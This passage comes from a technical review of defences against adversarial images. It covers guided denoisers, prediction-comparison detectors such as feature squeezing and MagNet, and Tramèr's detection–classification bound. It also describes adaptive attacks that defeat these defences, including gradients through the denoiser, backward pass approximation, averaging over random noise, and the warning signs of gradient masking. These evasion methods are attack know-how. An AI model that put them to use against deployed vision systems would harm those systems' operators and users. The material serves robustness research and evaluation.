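| U-Net, true-label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

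Changing the loss raised accuracy at size 4 from 20.0% to 75.2%, almost the level for clean images, and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. For random noise, the classification-trained denoiser of Wen and colleagues had gained only about a point over the pixel-trained one. The choice of loss matters much more when the perturbation is aligned with the classifier.

At the top layer, the relative change measured for the guided denoiser's images was close to that for Gaussian noise. The denoiser also needed less training than ensemble adversarial training, with fewer than 30 passes over adversarial versions of 30,000 photographs compared with about 200 passes over 1.2 million.

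The denoiser carried over to settings outside its training:

- **Another classifier.** A denoiser guided by Inception-v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet from 38.4% to 71.7% at size 16. One guided by the ResNet itself reached 72.9%.
- **New classes.** Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on 750 of the ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy at size 4 rose from 15.4% to 73.9%.

These results make it unlikely that the denoiser had merely memorised the classes or the quirks of one network. They are weaker evidence that it would work on new kinds of attack, because all the test attacks were single-step or repeated gradient-sign attacks, like those in training.

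A competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference tested each defence against a wider range of attacks, using 156 attack programs from other participants and 5,000 images that the teams had not seen. Liao and colleagues used the feature loss to train a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, and averaged the classifiers' scores. They came first of 107 teams, with a normalised score of 0.953 against 0.924 for the runner-up. Two of the four classifiers had also undergone ensemble adversarial training, so the denoisers alone don't explain the result.

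Later researchers addressed amplification in different ways. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) describes a denoiser trained on perturbations computed to disrupt the features behind the classifier's decision, without labels or examples of known attacks. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a classifier with denoising blocks between its layers. A related method uses a stability loss to train a denoiser on Gaussian noise for use with randomised smoothing.

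### A denoiser that adds noise

The guided denoiser raised accuracy by about 55 points at size 16, even though its output images were further in pixel values from the clean originals than the adversarial images were.

Liao and colleagues compared the perturbation that each denoiser subtracted with the one the attacker had added. Perfect removal would make the two equal. The pixel-trained U-Net subtracted too little on average, while the guided one subtracted too much, and its estimates scattered widely around the trend. They conclude that the guided U-Net cancels part of the attack and also adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the image towards the right label.

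A loss computed on class scores lets the denoiser change pixels in any way that doesn't affect those scores. The pixel-trained U-Net has a clearly higher PSNR but is nearly useless as a defence.

Diffusion models show the same pattern. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the average L2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the originals before and after a diffusion model cleaned the attacked images. The distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, although such cleaning makes classifiers more robust. When they fixed the model's internal random numbers, its outputs for slightly different versions of an image were much closer together than the inputs. A defence can work by producing nearly the same output for the clean and the attacked image, even if that output is some distance from the original.

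### The attacks ignored the denoiser

Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that every attack in their tests was oblivious, so the 75.2% measures accuracy only against attackers who are unaware of the defence.

The linear classifier shows what such a test misses. Suppose that the denoiser is linear too and multiplies the image by a matrix D. The pipeline's score is then:

w · (Dx) + b = (Dᵀw) · x + b

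A linear denoiser D followed by a linear classifier with weights w is another linear classifier, with weights Dᵀw. An attacker who knows D can align the perturbation with these new weights and regain the full factor of √d over random noise. The denoiser helps only to the extent that Dᵀw is shorter than w. Real denoisers aren't linear, but an attacker can still compute the gradient through them. Athalye and Carlini later reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0%, and Ford and colleagues found that the guided denoiser did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise either.

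Stronger tests give results much lower than 75.2%. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports a record 44.23% for its diffusion-based defence on ImageNet at the same L∞ limit of 4/255, under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the classifiers differ, but the larger difference is in what the attacks were designed to account for.

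## Detecting attacks by comparing predictions before and after denoising

Denoising an adversarial image can change the classifier's prediction even when it removes only part of the perturbation. A defender can therefore classify each image before and after denoising and treat a disagreement as a sign of attack. This test depends on the perturbation's effect on the classifier rather than its size, so it can detect perturbations far too small for an estimator of random noise to detect.

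For detection to work, the classifier must give clean images the same label before and after denoising, and attacked images a different one. Any change of label flags the image, even a change from one wrong label to another, so the denoiser doesn't have to restore the correct label. But if an attacked image keeps the attacker's label after denoising, the two predictions match and the attack goes undetected.

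### The score and the threshold

The simplest rule compares only the two labels, so it has no threshold to set. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, flag an image x whenever C(x) ≠ C(T(x)), where C(x) is the classifier's label for x and T is the filter.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare the full lists of class probabilities. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities for the original image and q₁, q₂, … those for the filtered one, then:

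score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

The score is 0 when the predictions are identical and 2 when the classifier is certain of one label before denoising and a different label after. If denoising changes the prediction from 90% cat and 10% dog to 30% cat and 70% dog, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Setting the threshold requires only clean images:

1. Compute the score for each image in a clean collection.
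2. Choose a threshold that no more than 5% of these scores exceed.
3. In use, flag every image that scores above the threshold.

The defender chooses the 5% limit on false alarms, and a stricter limit lets more attacks through. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues caught 84.5% of successful attacks with false alarms on 4.9% of clean images. When they raised the threshold to cut false alarms to 1.3%, the detector caught 61.9%. On MNIST, cutting false alarms from 4.0% to 0.4% reduced the share of successful attacks caught from 98.2% to 78.8%.

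### Simple filters against oblivious attacks

Feature squeezing uses simple filters instead of a convolutional denoiser. One rounds each colour value to a small number of levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block, which removes large changes to a few pixels. For colour images, Xu and colleagues added non-local means. A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so the detector computes a score for each filter and uses the highest.

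They tested it with up to eleven oblivious attacks per dataset, each on 100 images. These included the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, attacks that change only a few pixels, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

| Dataset | Threshold | False alarms | All successful attacks caught | Fast gradient sign attacks caught |
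|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 98.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.9% | 84.5% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.3% | 85.9% | 43.4% |

The thresholds depend on how much filtering changes the predictions for clean images. Rounding a handwritten digit to pure black and white barely affects the prediction, so even a tiny change in the score is suspicious. With colour photographs, filtering changes some clean predictions so much that the threshold has to be above 1.

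On the colour datasets, the oldest and simplest attack was the hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues suspect that the filters don't remove its larger perturbations because they are better suited to small ones. They chose each combination of filters for its detection rate on these same attacks, so the rates may be slightly lower for an unfamiliar attack.

On CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 median filter alone raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.3% to 77.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%. A detector that compares predictions before and after filtering avoids most of that loss, because images it doesn't flag keep their original predictions.

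### Setting the filter strength by entropy

A filter strong enough for a handwritten digit would ruin a photograph. Liang and colleagues therefore adjust the strength to the image's entropy, a measure of how widely its pixel values are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i, from 0 to 255. Entropy is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. For a colour image, the method averages the entropies of the three channels.

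| Entropy | Levels per colour value after rounding | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | No |
| Above 5 | 6 | Yes |

The smoothing averages pixels along a cross seven pixels wide and seven high. To limit blurring, the filter then keeps either the rounded or the smoothed value of each pixel, whichever is closer to the original.

Liang and colleagues tuned these settings using only the fast gradient sign method. They then tested the detector on that attack, on Carlini and Wagner's attacks and on DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. All these attacks were oblivious. The detector caught 20,590 of 21,673 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 461 of 21,673 clean ones. Filtering restored the original label for 94% of the adversarial images it caught.

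The headline result is an F1 score of 96.39%. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks caught, with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

About 80% of the adversarial images were handwritten digits, and many were versions of the same digits under different attack settings. Separating the published counts by dataset gives a less favourable result for photographs:

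| | Digits | ImageNet photographs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 17,375 | 4,298 | 21,673 |
| Attacks caught | 96.1% | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| False alarms | 1.0% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| F1 | 97.5% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

The photographs came from only three classes, zebras, pandas and cabs. F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and half the test images were attacked. If only one image in 100 were attacked, the same overall error rates would give an F1 score of 47% and a precision of 31%, so more than two thirds of alarms would be false.

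### MagNet's detector and reformer

Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) is closer to a pipeline with a trained denoiser. It uses autoencoders trained only on clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes its two stages:

1. The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for the autoencoder's reconstruction. It rejects the image if they differ too much, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It can also reject an image that differs too much from its own reconstruction.
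2. The reformer reconstructs any image that passes, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

The detector is meant for large perturbations and the reformer for small ones. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) also describes a simpler reformer that adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of reconstructing it.

Xu and colleagues compared MagNet, which uses a trained autoencoder, with feature squeezing, which uses a few fixed filters. At equal false-alarm rates, MagNet detected more of the successful attacks on MNIST (95.6% versus 78.8%) but fewer on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 (50.5% versus 61.9%).

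According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet withstood the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack when the attacker didn't know about MagNet. Even then, it did less well against an attack that limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

MagNet's designers also considered an attacker who knows about the defence but not the autoencoders' weights. They used a variety of autoencoders so that the attacker can't tell which one to target. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used the public code to train their own models and relied on adversarial examples transferring from one model to another. They concluded that MagNet is not robust under this threat model either, so keeping the weights secret gives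 little protection if an attacker can train a good enough copy.

### Denoising only the flagged images

In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) send only the flagged images to a denoiser instead of rejecting them, so a false alarm leads only to unnecessary filtering, not the loss of a clean image.

Their detector analyses the image directly, without comparing predictions. It subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides the result by the local standard deviation. In a clean photograph, the resulting values form a roughly bell-shaped histogram, and adversarial perturbations distort this shape. The detector summarises the histogram and the products of neighbouring values in 18 numbers, which a simple trained classifier uses to label the image as clean or attacked.

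The denoiser is BM3D, and a convolutional network sets its strength for each image. To train that network, Kherchouche and colleagues attacked 10,000 images with projected gradient descent and tried a range of filter strengths on each. The training target for each image was the strength whose output was closest in structure to the clean original, chosen from those that restored the correct label.

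In tests against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector caught every successful attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 98% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs. The false alarm rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.3%.

They tested the whole pipeline against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Some attacked a substitute network, some knew the classifier but not the defence, and some knew both. When attackers knew only the classifier, the pipeline labelled about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under projected gradient descent, but only 75.8% under a high-confidence version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. When they knew both, the attack computed its gradient as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST, 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and 34.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

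These last figures probably overstate the protection. Kherchouche and colleagues describe no attack designed to evade the detector, and an image that evades it reaches the classifier unfiltered. They also report more than 86% accuracy on MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.5 (pixels from 0 to 1). Within that limit, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, on which no classifier can do much better than 10%, so their attack was far from the strongest possible.

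### Attacks that make the two predictions agree

An attacker who knows about the comparison needs an image that the classifier mislabels both before and after denoising, with similar probabilities. That is harder than fooling the classifier once, but the attacker can add this condition to the loss that the attack optimises.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in this way. Feature squeezing and MagNet were not among them, but one detector blurred images with a 3 × 3 filter. In their summary of the study, Liang and colleagues report that this detector had an 80% success rate against oblivious attacks but that adaptive attacks broke it.

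The other nine used additional neural networks, statistical tests or randomisation. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Under adaptive attack, five gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector trained the classifier to recognise adversarial images as an additional class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that did not account for it, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% longer on average.

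He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one, with feature squeezing as one of the test cases. They attacked an early version that combined colour rounding with a median filter and succeeded on every image they tried. The average L2 length of the perturbation rose from 1.38 without the defence to 4.76 with it on MNIST, and from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The detector flags images with high scores, but the CIFAR-10 attacks had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean images.

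Combining three unrelated detectors didn't help much either. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the average perturbation length only from 0.11 to 0.18, partly because adversarial examples built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

Xu and colleagues replied by running He and colleagues' attack on their own final MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% or 24% when it had to produce a particular label. Many of the altered digits were hard to recognise. When they clipped the changes to an L∞ limit of 0.3, success rates fell to 1% or less, though an attack that optimised within that limit would probably do better.

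Randomly varying the black-and-white cutoff reduced the 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it back to 46.5%.

Liang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on 1,000 MNIST digits, and the attack succeeded on 67.4% of them. They modified Carlini and Wagner's method to require the same label before and after filtering. As they describe it, the attack checks this condition during the search but doesn't use the filter's gradient to find images that meet it. Carlini and Wagner warn that an obvious choice of loss can make a defence look much stronger than it is, so 67.4% is better read as a minimum. Neither group ran its adaptive test on photographs.

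### Why stability under Gaussian noise is not enough

A defender can also add noise instead of removing it. Classifiers usually give the same answer for a clean photograph with a little Gaussian noise, whereas an adversarial example just across a decision boundary can easily fall back. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, measure this with:

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + z)‖₁, with z ~ N(0, σ²)

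Here h(x) is the list of class probabilities, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences, as in feature squeezing's score. A large Δ suggests an attack.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this test alone separated clean images from oblivious attacks. It failed when the attacker added the average of Δ over random noise to the loss. The added term pushes the image deep into the region of the wrong label, where noise no longer changes the prediction. After about 100 steps, the Δ values of attacked images overlapped with those of clean images, and the attacked images' values then fell further.

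Yu and colleagues therefore added a second test. Natural photographs lie close to a decision boundary in a few directions, so a gradient attack can change their labels in very few steps, while changing the label of an image deep inside a class's region takes more steps. Their detector runs such an attack on every input and flags the image if the label takes too many steps to change.

Passing one test makes it harder to pass the other. When the attacker used small optimisation steps, the noise test caught 58.5% of attacks and the distance test aimed at a chosen label caught 20.5%. With large steps, the noise test caught 6.6% and the distance test caught 72.4%. The combined detector caught at least 49% of attacks on ImageNet across the settings tested, with false alarms on 20% of clean images. The attacker knew the whole detector and had a generous L∞ limit of 0.1, so the changes to the image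 were often visible.

Under the same kind of attack and at the same false-alarm rate, feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of the attacked images, while flagging images at random would have caught 20%.

Even so, the combined detector is hard to use in practice. It wrongly flags one clean image in five and takes about five seconds per image. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 10% cuts the worst-case detection rate to 26%. On CIFAR-10, where classifiers tolerate much less noise, the worst-case detection rate was 37% with a 20% false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues designed the attacks on their own detector, so a better attack could lower all these detection rates.

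### From a strong detector to a strong classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust up to distance ε yields a classifier robust up to ε/2. Detecting an attack is therefore closer in difficulty to labelling the attacked image correctly than it seems.

A robust detector here means one that labels the clean image x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The classifier handles a possibly attacked image x̂ as follows:

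1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search must find an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector never accepts an image that close to x with a wrong label, so the label of x′ is correct.

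Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε.

The main limit is that step 2 can take too long to compute. When the detector is a neural network, this step requires searching a vast space of images for one the detector accepts, and no known method can do this reliably in a reasonable time. A good detector therefore doesn't give the defender a usable classifier, and the theorem doesn't rule out efficient detectors that outperform every efficient classifier.

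Tramèr argues that the result is still a useful check on published claims. The construction needs no extra training data, and evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help.

The check converts a detector's results into a minimum robust accuracy, counting rejected attacks as successes:

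robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate)

Tramèr compared this figure for 14 published detectors with the accuracy of the best known classifiers at half the perturbation size. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied 67%, while the best classifier reached 54%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Yu and colleagues' detector, which had been tested against adaptive attacks, implied a much more believable 7%, compared with the best classifier's 5%.

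The same calculation casts doubt on the results of Kherchouche and colleagues, which Tramèr did not examine. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught every attack with a false alarm rate of 2.0%, and their classifier's error rate was 1.5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 96.5% at an L∞ limit of 0.03, and therefore the existence of a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half that limit, 0.015, or about 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255.

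Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the predicted factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at an L∞ limit of 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 efficiently, without the search.

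## When the attacker knows the denoiser is there

### One network, one gradient

A denoiser g followed by a classifier f computes f(g(x)), which is simply a longer network. An attacker who has both parts can find the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels by the chain rule:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

The second factor is the bare classifier's gradient, evaluated at the denoised image. J contains the rate at which each output pixel value of the denoiser changes with each input pixel value, and multiplying the classifier's gradient by J's transpose gives the gradient with respect to the denoiser's input. For a 224 × 224 colour image, J has about 22.7 billion entries, so software computes the product without writing J out, by working backwards through the denoiser one layer at a time, as it does in training.

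Training Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser already includes most of this calculation. An attacker only has to continue the backpropagation to the input pixels.

Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser from Liao's team, using the team's released code and trained model. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the denoiser and classifier together, with an L∞ limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also succeeded every time they aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label. Liao's team had measured 75.2% accuracy at the same attack size, but with attacks that ignored the denoiser.

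### What an oblivious test is worth

Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence. Many earlier schemes already resist oblivious attacks, so another scheme that does the same adds little. Even a black-box attacker, as they use the term, may know the method and lack only its parameters. In their experience, schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

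Someone attacking a hosted service doesn't have the denoiser's weights, but the attack on MagNet succeeded without them. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers can't reach the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, and that an attack exceeding a defence's stated limits does not break its claim. However, the small secrets they allow, such as fresh random noise, must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A denoiser's weights are harder to replace than random noise.

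*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a defence that hides how the detector prepares its input. The attackers trained many substitute models with different preparation settings and optimised their examples against all of them at once. With enough substitutes, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They needed less computation when they estimated the hidden settings first.

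Defences can still do well against attackers who only send queries. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the success rate of one such attack on a voice-recognition system from 76.6% to 2.4%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found randomised defences quite resistant to query attacks, probably because random answers make the attacker's estimate of a useful direction unreliable. However, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes adaptive attacks in the black-box setting as largely unexplored, so these results may partly reflect how little effort has gone into breaking such defences.

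### Steps without a useful gradient

Some defences contain a step that blocks the gradient. If a filter rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the image forwards through the real pipeline, including the rounding, but on the backward pass replaces the step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation. A denoiser's output resembles its input, so the simplest approximation is a function that returns its input unchanged. J then drops out of the formula, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the denoised image. The attacker can also train a network to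 imitate the defence and use that network's gradient. Each attack step is less accurate than with a true gradient, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Athalye and Carlini used this approximation to attack Pixel Deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. Accuracy fell to 0%. Attacks aimed at a chosen label succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant that the classifier gave the image that label in nine runs out of ten.

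The approximation can also weaken an attack when the true gradient is available. With the linear classifier and the idealised denoiser that deletes 99% of all directions, an attacker who uses the approximation perturbs the image along w, and the denoiser removes most of the perturbation. A perturbation of the same length along the surviving part of w moves the score ten times as far.

Sabre, a published defence, puts a denoising convolutional network in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that their test code mistakenly computed gradients as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged, although the denoiser's own gradient was usable. Changing one line to remove this approximation reduced accuracy under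 attack to 0%.

Sabre's designers revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each version. The first revision added a rounding step, but the gradient of the step's supposedly smooth version pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The second rounded the denoiser's inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero, and the defence seemed to reach 90% accuracy. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. Against the last version, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

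### Averaging over the defence's noise

If the defence adds fresh noise z to every input, the gradient changes from one run to the next. A perturbation fitted to one draw of the noise may fail on the next. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x + z)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(g(x + zᵢ)), y), for k random draws zᵢ

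Researchers call this expectation over transformation. With k draws, the random part of the estimate shrinks by a factor of √k, so two draws leave 71% of it and 20 draws leave 22%. Successive attack steps also average out some of the noise. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 draws as typical. It adds that the test should average the defence's predictions over enough draws before counting an attack as successful, because one unlucky draw can make a sound defence look broken.

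Randomness itself may add little robustness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) built deterministic versions of three random defences, attacked both kinds with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, and found the deterministic versions about as robust. In deployment, randomness can help an attacker who can retry. If an image has a 5% chance of fooling the system on each independent attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success.

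Both tools are now routine. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) used them against twelve image filters that need no training. The attack targeted a small classifier that sends an image to a larger one in the cloud whenever its confidence is low, and it lowered that confidence to overload the cloud service. The adaptive attacks defeated the filters tested.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

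A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples still exist but following the gradients no longer finds them. Gradient attacks then fail, and the defence looks robust until someone attacks it another way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* names three causes: steps whose gradient is missing or wrong, randomness, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. It examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

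Masking often leaves signs in the published numbers:

- Accuracy rises under attack, or a many-step attack does worse than a single step. On spoken commands, Sabre scored 83.6% with no attack and 95.7% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent.
- Attackers with less information do better. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used a compression network called Hyperprior as the filter in front of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 78.8% when the attack used Hyperprior's true gradient, 48.8% when it ignored the filter, and 1.0% when it used the gradient of a network trained to imitate it.
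- Accuracy stays high however large the perturbation. Like Kherchouche and colleagues, Sabre's designers report an impossibly high score at an L∞ limit of 0.5 (pixels from 0 to 1), in their case about 93%.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed.

None of these requires access to the code. Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model, screenshots of Sabre's published results and a checklist of common errors. It correctly identified the impossible score at 0.5 and the rise in accuracy under attack.

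Evaluators can also test the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) plants adversarial examples in the defended system and checks whether the attack finds them. If it misses them, its failure to find others isn't evidence that none exist. This test would have flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

The idea behind a defence can still be useful even if the defence fails an evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tested a series of published defences, says that some versions of the techniques used in them may well improve robustness.

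### A worked case: noise and a bilateral filter

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, by Stalder and colleagues, includes enough detail to show how much a result depends on the attack. Their filter adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 on pixel values from 0 to 1, then applies ten rounds of bilateral filtering. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with this filter in place. The table gives accuracy when the L∞ perturbation is limited to 0.03, about 8/255.

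| Defence | Clean | Standard attack | Attack averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 rounds of filtering in use | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial training, no filter | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Averaging roughly halved the score of the basic combination, from 36.5% to 18.9%. That is still far above the 0.2% scored without a defense, but the true figure is probably lower because the averaging attack used only two draws of the noise per step instead of the usual 10 to 30.

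The averaging attack also runs for 50 steps, while the standard attack runs for 10. The last row helps separate the effect of the extra steps from that of averaging, because an adversarially trained classifier has no randomness to average over. It still lost 7.8 points, presumably to the extra steps, while the 50-round filter lost 16.5. The two defences look equal under the standard attack, but adversarial training leads by almost ten points under the stronger one.

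#### Why the two might complement each other

Stalder and colleagues give a geometric reason why noise should stop attacks that a filter misses. They assume that the slightly altered versions of an image that the classifier gets wrong fill a region of fixed volume. A filter is weakest when this region is a thin filament that reaches almost to the original image. Noise easily moves an image out of a filament but often leaves it inside a thick ball. An attack that survives both the filter and the noise needs a region that is thick and close to the original, which takes more volume.

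The argument assumes a filter that leaves clean images untouched, which Stalder and colleagues concede no real filter does. They also call their inferences about the actual shape of these regions qualitative and untested. The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory. Against the standard attack, the separate gains from noise and filtering sum to 26.1 points, while using both adds 36.2. Under averaging, the corresponding figures are 12.8 and 18.7. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a limit of 0.015, noise alone scored 38.2% under the standard attack and the combination 37.9%. The noise there was stronger, and Stalder and colleagues suspect that each method alone had already achieved most of the possible gain.

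Masking could explain part of the benefit. The researchers designed another attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the bilateral filter alone, because the noise averages to zero. Against this attack, the defence still gave a smaller gain but lost the unusually large advantage it had shown at bigger perturbations. They attribute that advantage to masking by the filter. Their shortcut is only approximate because a bilateral filter is not linear, so filtering the clean image does not give exactly the average of the filtered noisy images.

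#### With adversarial training

The researchers also trained larger classifiers on attacked images with the filter in place and tested them with AutoAttack, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their best model scored 74.32%, slightly above the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained model without a filter, with about 35% as much training computation. When AutoAttack averaged over the noise, the filtered model's score fell to 73.00%, below that of the unfiltered model, which isn't random and so has no noise to average over. The filtered model is also less accurate on clean images, at 90.1% against 93.7%.

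The reduction in computation is the better-supported result. A smaller classifier scored 61.6% without the filter and 67.2% with it, even under averaging. The largest classifier gained only 1.6 points over published results for the same design trained with three times as much artificial data. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large, thoroughly trained networks may learn similar processing on their own.

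Defenders can also apply adversarial training to the denoiser. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) keeps the target classifier fixed and trains the pre-processing network on attacks computed against the full pipeline.

### Realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

Räber and colleagues tested filters that compress an image and reconstruct it, which discards fine detail much as denoising does. Some compression networks are trained only to stay close to the original pixels. Others are also trained for realism, meaning that their reconstructions as a group should be statistically indistinguishable from natural photographs. These networks generate plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, where compression has removed the original detail.

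One network, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so the researchers could change realism while keeping the rest of the design. They attacked it on ImageNet with its true gradient at an L∞ limit of 4/255:

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Testing with only the ten-step attack would have overstated the high-realism defence's accuracy under attack by 17 points. Part of its advantage comes from higher accuracy on clean images, but it also keeps a larger share of that accuracy after 400 steps, 31% compared with 17%.

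Räber and colleagues argue that this is not masking. Imitation networks and other adaptive attacks did little or no better than attacks using the true gradient at this size. They also mapped how the loss varies around attacked images and found it no more jagged with high realism than with low. But both maps were about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's, so some masking probably affects both settings, and 19.2% is best treated as an upper bound. Placing the filter in front of 11 leading adversarially trained models, which were already robust, lowered accuracy in every case.

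### A purifier for speaker verification

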